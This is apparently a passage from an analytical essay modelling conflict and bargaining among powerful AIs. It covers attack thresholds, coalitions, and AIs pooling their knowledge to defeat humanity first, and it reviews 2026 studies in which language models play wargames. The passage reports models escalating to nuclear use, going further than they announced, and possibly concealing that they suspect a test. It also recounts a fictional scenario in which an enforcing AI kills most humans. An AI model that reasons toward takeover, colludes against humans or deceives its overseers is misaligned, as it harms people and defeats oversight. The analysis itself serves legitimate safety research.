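In the model, every outcome except total victory is worthless. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils can't both have everything, but they could divide the universe 70–30, or jointly build something that pursues both goals in those proportions. The usual defence of the model's assumption, that each AI must eventually destroy the other because they can't both succeed, does not account for these compromises.

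With $N$ equally strong AIs, a final war gives each a $1/N$ chance of getting all the resources, while an equal division gives each $1/N$ of them for certain. An AI whose utility is linear in resources would be indifferent between the two if war destroyed nothing, so any destruction makes the division better. A risk-averse AI would strongly prefer the division. With 15 AIs and square-root utility, the division gives each AI a utility of √(1/15), or about 0.26, while war gives each an expected utility of about 0.07.

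Some pairs of AIs have directly opposed goals, so they have nothing to divide. If one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible, whatever helps one hurts the other by the same amount. Such pairs are probably rare among AIs that companies have trained for similar work. The more common obstacle to cooperation is the commitment problem, in which each AI may suspect that the others plan to take its share later.

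An AI still has reason to hurry when resources are divided, because every newcomer strong enough to cause trouble will want a share. But dividing resources does change what an AI gives up by attacking. The model sets the value of both cooperation and failure at zero, so the attack threshold is zero and any chance of victory is worth taking. If humans could credibly offer the AI a tenth of what victory is worth, it would turn down both the 1 percent gamble and the 7 percent one. The stream of doomed attacks therefore depends on the assumption that nobody has offered the weaker AIs anything.

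### More rivals favour defence

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two-agent model, the leader wins if it attacks before the follower's defence is ready. They extend this model to any number of AIs. In the extended model, a finished defence protects an AI against all the others, but an attacker has to beat each rival separately and divide its resources among the attacks.

In the running example, the follower is about 90 days behind. Suppose it needs three days to build a defence, and the leader needs 21 days to prepare an attack on one rival. The leader then has 93 days to prepare. If preparation time grows in proportion to the number of targets, the leader can attack four such rivals after 84 days, but not five, which would take 105 days. If the rivals are only a month behind, the leader has 33 days, which isn't enough to prepare for even two of them.

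The probabilities also multiply. If the outcomes are independent, a leader with a 90 percent chance of beating each rival has a 59 percent chance of beating all five and a 35 percent chance of beating all ten. But the outcomes might not be independent. If all the rivals run similar software, a single flaw could disable them all, and the extra rivals would add little protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a more varied population of AIs would be harder for one AI to disable and would have more to trade. They also warn that developers might then be unable to align all the AIs by the same method.

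**Not knowing who leads.** An AI might be sure that the gap between first and second place is six months but think it has only a 50 percent chance of being in first. This uncertainty lowers its chance of winning if it attacks, as in the two-agent case, and also raises the chance that another AI is about to attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank being caught without a defence as the worst outcome, because the victim is permanently disabled, whereas an AI whose attack fails can survive. Building a defence is therefore the safer choice. If ten AIs all seem equally likely to be in front, each has only a 10 percent chance of being the leader and faces nine possible attackers.

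This argument assumes that AIs do not bargain. If they do, the same uncertainty that discourages an attack could ruin a negotiation, as it can between two AIs. If three AIs each put their own chance of victory at 50 percent and expect to lose a tenth of the total by fighting, each insists on at least 40 percent, so together they demand 120 percent of the total.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar outcome, with several powerful AIs, is safer for humans than one dominant AI. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI is 90 percent likely not to share them. Among 20 AIs, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one does, and humans could form an alliance with it. Wu suggests that even an AI indifferent to humans might protect them if it thought their extinction would help its rivals more than itself.

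The 88 percent figure also assumes independence, which is doubtful for AIs that companies train in much the same way. Humans could also die in a war between AIs that was not about humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that encouraging more AI projects might not make humanity safer overall, because it would also make it harder to agree not to build power-seeking AIs at all, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

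### A lead over each rival is not a lead over all of them

The contest success function gives a rough idea of a coalition's chances of winning. The table assumes that the rivals are equally strong, that their strengths add up when they fight together, and that each side's chance of victory is proportional to its strength. It uses two leads from the earlier examples: a six-month lead at tenfold growth a year and the 38-fold peak after a unique insight.

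| Rivals fighting together | Leader 3.2 times as capable as each | Leader 38 times as capable as each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 97% |
| 2 | 62% | 95% |
| 3 | 52% | 93% |
| 10 | 24% | 79% |

A few allies make a big difference against a leader in a gradual take-off, but hardly any against a leader with a unique insight. To have an 80 percent chance of beating three allied rivals, a leader must be 12 times as capable as each of them, compared with four times as capable as a single rival. If capability grows tenfold a year, the necessary lead rises from about seven months to 13. Adding the rivals' capabilities together probably overstates the coalition's strength, since three AIs that have all made the same discoveries do not have three times as many ideas.

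The leader could try to defeat its rivals one at a time, taking over each one's computers before attacking the next. If chances are proportional to strength, this makes no difference. Its chance of beating three rivals in a row is 3.2/4.2 × 4.2/5.2 × 5.2/6.2, or 52 percent, the same as against all three together. If chances are proportional to the square of strength, it has a 53 percent chance against all three together but an 83 percent chance against one after another. In that case the rivals have to unite before the first attack. Kokotajlo, in the 2019 argument about gradual take-off, compared military powers with chess-style ratings and put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, a 91 percent chance of winning. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, a 15 percent chance. But Germany had conquered much of Europe before that coalition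 came together.

In one version of the model with multiplying rivals, any weapon that can defeat humanity can also defeat the other AIs. As soon as one AI is close to getting such a weapon, all the others have reason to help humans stop that AI. If they succeed, the next strongest AI becomes the target. Humans might benefit from playing the AIs off against one another, but the AIs would protect them only from plans that also threatened other AIs.

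Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would form. He noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one, but they don't usually try. He expected two or three alliances of about equal strength instead. A large coalition would also have trouble keeping its research from the leader, because it would contain many people who might leak or sell secrets, while the leader, a single organisation, would have fewer. If the coalition couldn't keep secrets, the leader would have the coalition's ideas as well as its own.

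Christiano replied that the rest of the world already works like a coalition, since a leader that wants other companies' private technology has to pay for it. This brought the two men back to their dispute about how long a project can keep its own ideas private without losing out.

Both men were mostly discussing whether a coalition could out-research the leader. A coalition that only wants to prevent a conquest has an easier task. Its members can keep their discoveries to themselves and agree on something simpler, such as cutting off the leader's electricity if it attacks any of them. They would still have to act in time, which looks feasible if the leader needs months to prepare and much less feasible if it needs days.

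**Betrayal between allies.** AIs that plan to fight each other later could still pool their knowledge to defeat humanity first. In a payoff table from the debate over multiplying rivals, two allies that both wait each have a 50 percent chance of final victory. If only one attacks, its chance rises to 51 percent and the other's falls to 10 percent. If both attack, each has a 20 percent chance. Attacking is better whatever the other does, so the alliance collapses.

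These numbers make the alliance look more fragile than it has to be. An AI gains only one point by betraying a partner that waits. If the betrayer would also lose more than one point, for example because a third AI would stop trusting it, two allies that expected each other to wait would both wait. They would still attack if they expected an attack, unless the loss was more than 10 points. A bigger problem is that allies grow at different speeds. The slower one can see that its position gets worse every month, and may do best to attack early or tell humans what its partner is planning.

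**Two against one.** Suppose three equal AIs each hold a third of everything. Two of them could attack the other and split the winnings equally. If chances are proportional to strength, the attackers win two times out of three, and each can expect half of two-thirds, which is the third it already has. They gain nothing even if the war destroys nothing. If chances are proportional to the square of strength, they win four times out of five, and each can expect 0.4 of the total. If the war destroys a tenth of everything, each can still expect 0.36, which is more than the third it started with, but if it destroys a fifth, that falls to 0.32 and attacking leaves them worse off. The threatened AI could offer one of the attackers a larger share to change sides, but the AI left out could then make a better offer. A deal among three AIs therefore needs some way to stop them from endlessly switching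 partners.

### Merging, and enforcing a deal among several AIs

AIs might eventually solve this problem in ways that states cannot, by merging their intentions or opening their minds for inspection. Current AIs can't merge. If the ability develops gradually, humans should see AIs combining into larger and larger groups and would have time to object. Humans would not have that time if the ability arrived suddenly, or after AIs had gained most of the power.

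Company mergers are a poor guide to how AIs would behave. When two AI companies merge, the owners of both receive shares, but the new company may keep only one of the two AIs. An AI with goals of its own would have no reason to welcome a merger in which it was discarded.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a more even-handed method, in which rival AIs jointly design a new AI whose first priority is to enforce their agreement. Each side then replaces its chips with ones that can run only the new AI. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30 percent of its own computers that now enforce the agreement.

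Suppose that two sides each start with 100 units of strength and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A side that breaks the agreement at the start has a 50 percent chance of winning. When the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has 70 units against 130, or a 35 percent chance, and at 80 percent complete, its chance is 10 percent. For a leader 3.2 times as strong as its rival, the chance falls from 76 percent at the start to 53 percent when the replacement is 30 percent complete. The temptation to break the agreement is greatest at the start, so the parties still need some other protection for the first few months.

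The method also requires knowing how to give a superhuman AI a fixed purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that anyone who can align such an AI to a written specification can align it to a treaty. Nobody can do either reliably yet. If several parties check the design, the least capable would be the easiest to fool.

*AI 2027* is a fictional forecast in which one company, OpenBrain, leads the American AI race. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from similar premises, but its three American companies are almost level, which better matches the gaps between companies in late 2026. In both stories, the AIs end up making a deal.

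| | *AI 2027* | The 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| American rivals | Three to nine months behind | Two companies, each one month behind |
| Leading Chinese project | About two months behind when the story splits into two endings | Over six months behind at first |
| Alliances | In one ending, the American and Chinese AIs support each other against humans | The two trailing American companies merge, and OpenBrain's AI allies with the Chinese AI |
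| Settlement | In one ending, a compromise between the two AIs' goals; in the other, most of space for the stronger American AI | Half of space for the Chinese AI, a quarter for OpenBrain's AI and a quarter for the merged company's AI, on behalf of the United States and its allies |
| Enforcement | An AI that both sides design | An AI that all three design |

The settlement in the 2026 scenario is surprisingly generous to the weaker side. The two allied AIs get 75 percent of space, although they put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent and expect it to fall because their opponent has more computing power. In Fearon's model, the stronger side would concede at most its opponent's chance of victory plus its own cost of war. To concede 75 percent when that chance is 10 percent, it must put its cost of war at 65 percent or more of everything at stake.

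The scenario's explanation is that the merged company's AI is risk-averse and cares about the people who would die. The other two AIs also want little from Earth, so humans can keep it. Different goals make this division easier, contrary to the assumption that they must lead to a fight. The concession still looks too large for a side that expects to be far ahead within months. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, finds it somewhat too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out.

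Neither story is evidence that real AIs would settle. They also do not support each other much, because some of the same people worked on both and the second borrowed the idea of an enforcing AI from the first. The second story's main author tried endings without an enforcing AI and ran into problems, but could not tell whether they came from a lack of imagination or from something real about the situation.

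The stories are more useful for seeing what a settlement would need. In the 2026 scenario, the alliance between OpenBrain's AI and the Chinese AI lasts because neither can seize power alone. That constraint doesn't protect their deal with the merged company's AI, because any party might soon become strong enough to break it. The AI Futures Project therefore has them shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power at first. Meanwhile, they watch closely for hidden data centres and biological weapons, and factories spend nearly a year making the special chips.

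A settlement among AIs can also leave humans out. European powers mostly avoided fighting one another while they divided up Africa, but that peace did not benefit the people who lived there. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, humans celebrate what they believe is a peace treaty between America and China, and the AI that enforces it later kills nearly all of them.

Neither kind of settlement suits a unique-insight take-off. A leader that expected to be 38 times as capable as its rivals within four months would lose that advantage by agreeing to a shutdown. If it refused, the special chips would arrive months too late to restrain it. Three companies a month apart would give up much less by stopping together, because none of them could count on staying ahead.

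## Checking the prediction against how AI models behave in conflict games

The attack threshold assumes an AI that has goals of its own and weighs the same options the same way each time. Current models fit this assumption poorly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models prompts about nuclear crises and ran each prompt five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Some of this variation comes from the randomness in how models normally choose words. Even so, an AI that maximised expected value would switch like this only if it were almost indifferent between the options.

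Experiments can still show which way models lean, and what pushes them towards attack or towards a deal.

### Cooperation in standard games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories built from six standard two-player games. GPT-5.1 screened 1,612 entries in an MIT catalogue of AI risks and picked out the 604 in which several parties' choices affect one another. It matched each to the games that fitted it, wrote a story for each match, and then scored the stories for realism and correct structure. About 85 percent passed. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice.

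Each model played against a copy of itself. The table gives the average share of cases that ended in the best joint outcome.

| Game | The difficulty | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the other side does | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to back down, but a clash is the worst result | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if the other side cooperates too | 57% |
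| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
| Coordination | Both need to pick the same option | 80% |
| No conflict | None | 100% |

Models varied widely around these averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the cooperative outcome 98 percent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast reached it 2 percent of the time.

The stag hunt result matters most for the proposal to make peace more valuable through trade. Large enough gains from trade would turn the choice between war and peace into a stag hunt, and the models failed at that game in more than 40 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 did worse in the stag hunt (31 percent) than in the prisoner's dilemma (59 percent), although a purely selfish player has a reason to cooperate only in the stag hunt. That pattern is hard to explain with any stable set of selfish goals.

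Models came much closer to the theory when they were given only the numbers. They defected about 91 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with the story removed. Adding explicit payoffs to the full story had a smaller effect in the same direction. Perhaps the bare version resembles a textbook exercise with a known answer, while the story brings in what models have learned about how responsible people behave. Either way, one can't infer a model's goals from a single version of the game.

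Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only three. In Chicken, contracts increased the share of head-on clashes from 6 to 38 percent, because models often pressed ahead after reading that the other side would back down. The contract results are a little discouraging for deals between AIs, though the contracts were only extra sentences in a prompt and nobody enforced them.

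All six games put both players in the same position, with equal power. This was deliberate, to isolate the choice between cooperating and defecting. The results are therefore relevant to companies that are nearly level, and much less so to a leader far ahead of its rivals.

### A strong ally and a weak one

The American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark is a natural test of unequal power, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) models it as a game. In the simplest version, the United States offers partnership or applies pressure, and Denmark accepts or resists. The United States gets 3 from pressure and 2 from partnership if Denmark accepts, or 0 and −1 if Denmark resists. Under pressure, Denmark gets 1 by accepting and 0 by resisting. The theory therefore predicts that the United States applies pressure and Denmark accepts.

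In their simulation, eight models played 3,604 games as the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, economic pressure or a military build-up. In the English-language baseline, 87 percent of the actions were cooperative.

That is a long way from the prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The figure seems to cover all six roles, and most of them had little prospect of coercing anyone. Also, 317 of the 2,572 English games look like mock runs, in which a program stood in for the models. When a call to a real model failed, as about 3 percent did, the simulator recorded a cooperative offer. These problems probably don't overturn the headline figure, because if the mock runs were spread evenly across conditions, and all of them and all the errors counted as cooperation,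 the cooperation rate among genuine answers would still be about 85 percent.

Another result probably doesn't hold up. Adl and Williams found 58 games in which the United States gained concessions without coercion, and they treat this as an ability that only three of the models have. But 49 of those games were in Danish or Chinese, and in their own checks they could not confirm any game in either language as genuine.

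The prompt's framing had a large effect even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the prompt presented American acquisition as a real possibility, escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent of all actions. The share rose for all eight models, least for Claude Opus 4.7 and most for Kimi K2.6. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the share was 10.9 percent.

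The pair also tried to infer the models' goals from their choices by estimating how much weight each model put on its own gain, fairness, reciprocity and so on. According to their formula, Kimi K2.6 should have had the most room for cooperation, but it was the most escalatory model in the study. This is a reason to be cautious about using a measured utility function to calculate the attack threshold.

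### Nuclear crises

Models were far more aggressive in the crisis simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something.

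The rules explain part of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding meant losing territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. As in Saklakov's model, neither side could propose a deal, so we can't tell from the games whether the models would have accepted a good one.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models single questions with five possible answers. Every model chose it less than 2 percent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of responses. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, crossed the tactical threshold 64 percent of the time in Payne's games. Part of the difference is that longer games give a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. But if it had a 2 percent chance each turn, it would use them at least once in only about 28 percent of games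 of the average length, 16 turns. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the stories and having an opponent who retaliates.

In a small check, Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, models rejected both in 14 of 24 responses. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is roughly the approach that follows from a bargaining model.

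In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, mostly because it showed restraint while its opponents escalated. It won six of the eight games with a fixed last turn, and its typical peak of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. A player that will lose at the deadline gains nothing by waiting, much like a follower whose chance of victory is about to collapse. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, including one in which the enemy was about to launch a first strike, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

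*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives cleaner evidence from a repeated game in which both sides gain from restraint but either can strike first. Telling the agents when the game would end made war more likely, and adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Many of the wars started almost immediately, so the agents were not simply keeping the peace until the last round. In the Greenland simulation, by contrast, casting Russia as a spoiler lowered escalation from 22.2 to 16.1 percent, but Russia was already a player there and only its instructions changed.

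### Experiments with unequal or shifting power

The most direct test of relative power is a resource-sharing game with no fighting. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew money from a shared pool of 120 dollars, which doubled after each round up to that limit. In the equal version, each copy could take up to 30 dollars a round. In another version, one agent, the king, moved last and could take everything left in the pool. Across eleven models and several versions of the game, giving one agent more power cut the share of pools that lasted all twelve rounds by up to 87.3 percent.

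This looks like a leader exploiting its strength, but some of the kings did badly as a result. GPT-4o-mini's kings took nearly everything in the first round, which ended the game. All four agents together earned about 42 points, while each agent in the equal version earned about 258. A king that cared only about its own total should have kept the pool from running out for as long as possible. In the games that lasted, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 did roughly that. They took little at first and a large share in the final round, as one might fear from a leader that keeps a deal only while it needs its partners.

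The kings in Borah's study had the same power throughout, and their subjects could not fight back. Jensen and colleagues varied which country the model advised, and the rate of nuclear threats and strikes ranged from 10 percent for the United States to 31 percent for North Korea. But the countries differ in doctrine, reputation and everything else that models have read about them, as well as in power.

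Payne came closest to testing a shift in power, with scenarios about a rising state and a declining one. In every one of these games, models argued for acting before the balance changed. However, the scenarios only described the rise, and the simulated forces changed through combat losses alone. In its reasoning, Claude attributed the warning that "this opportunity may not come again" to the scenario. Repeating an argument from the prompt shows that a model can follow it, but not that the model would have thought of it unprompted.

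None of these experiments varies how fast power shifts, which is the main difference between the two kinds of take-off. One that did could reuse the earlier example in which the follower's chance of victory falls from 40 to 5 percent. Two models divide ten points in each of ten rounds. The leader makes an offer, and either side can go to war, which gives the winner everything still to come but costs each side a tenth of it. In one version, the follower's chance drops all at once after the first round. In the other, it falls by five points a round. (These numbers are illustrative.)

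| How the follower's chance falls | Value of attacking at once | Most the leader can credibly offer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once after round one | 30 | 23.5 | Follower attacks |
| Over seven rounds | 30 | 50.5 | A deal can hold |

A third version would keep the sudden drop but have the software enforce the leader's promises. The attacks should then mostly disappear if the commitment problem causes them. If they continue, the models are reacting to something else, such as the wording. Other versions could hide the drop from the follower, to imitate a secret breakthrough, or start the leader further ahead. Each version would need many runs and at least two wordings, one about war and one about an everyday task such as dividing a budget.

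### Which inputs these studies can inform

In all of these experiments, the prompt assigns the model its role and goals. A model playing a declining superpower is partly predicting how that country's leader would talk, and it loses nothing if the country is destroyed. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and later systems may have entirely different goals.

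Models might also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of their models for signs of this, and it found almost none. This is mildly reassuring about present models, but an AI with its own goals that was still under human control would have good reason to look cooperative and to keep any suspicion of a test out of its written reasoning. So peaceful results are weakest as evidence about the kind of AI the threshold describes.

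Estimates of a future AI's chance of victory have to come from outside these games, because the experimenter or the rules set the chance within them. The games also can't show what a future AI would gain from winning or lose by failing. They can show how a model chooses once it has those numbers, including how it treats risk. Suppose a guaranteed deal is worth 30 percent as many points as victory, and failure is worth nothing. As the experimenter raises the chance of victory, a model that maximises expected points should switch to attacking at 30 percent, and one with square-root utility at about 55 percent. If the switching point moves whenever the story changes, the model has no single threshold to measure.

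Games can also help estimate how likely an AI is to keep its word, which affects what terms are worth accepting in a deal. In Payne's tournament, models announced a move each turn before making one. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4's moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At high levels, it went further than announced in 60 percent of cases, and its opponents never adjusted. A follower that judged such a leader by its record on small promises would trust it too much when more was at stake.
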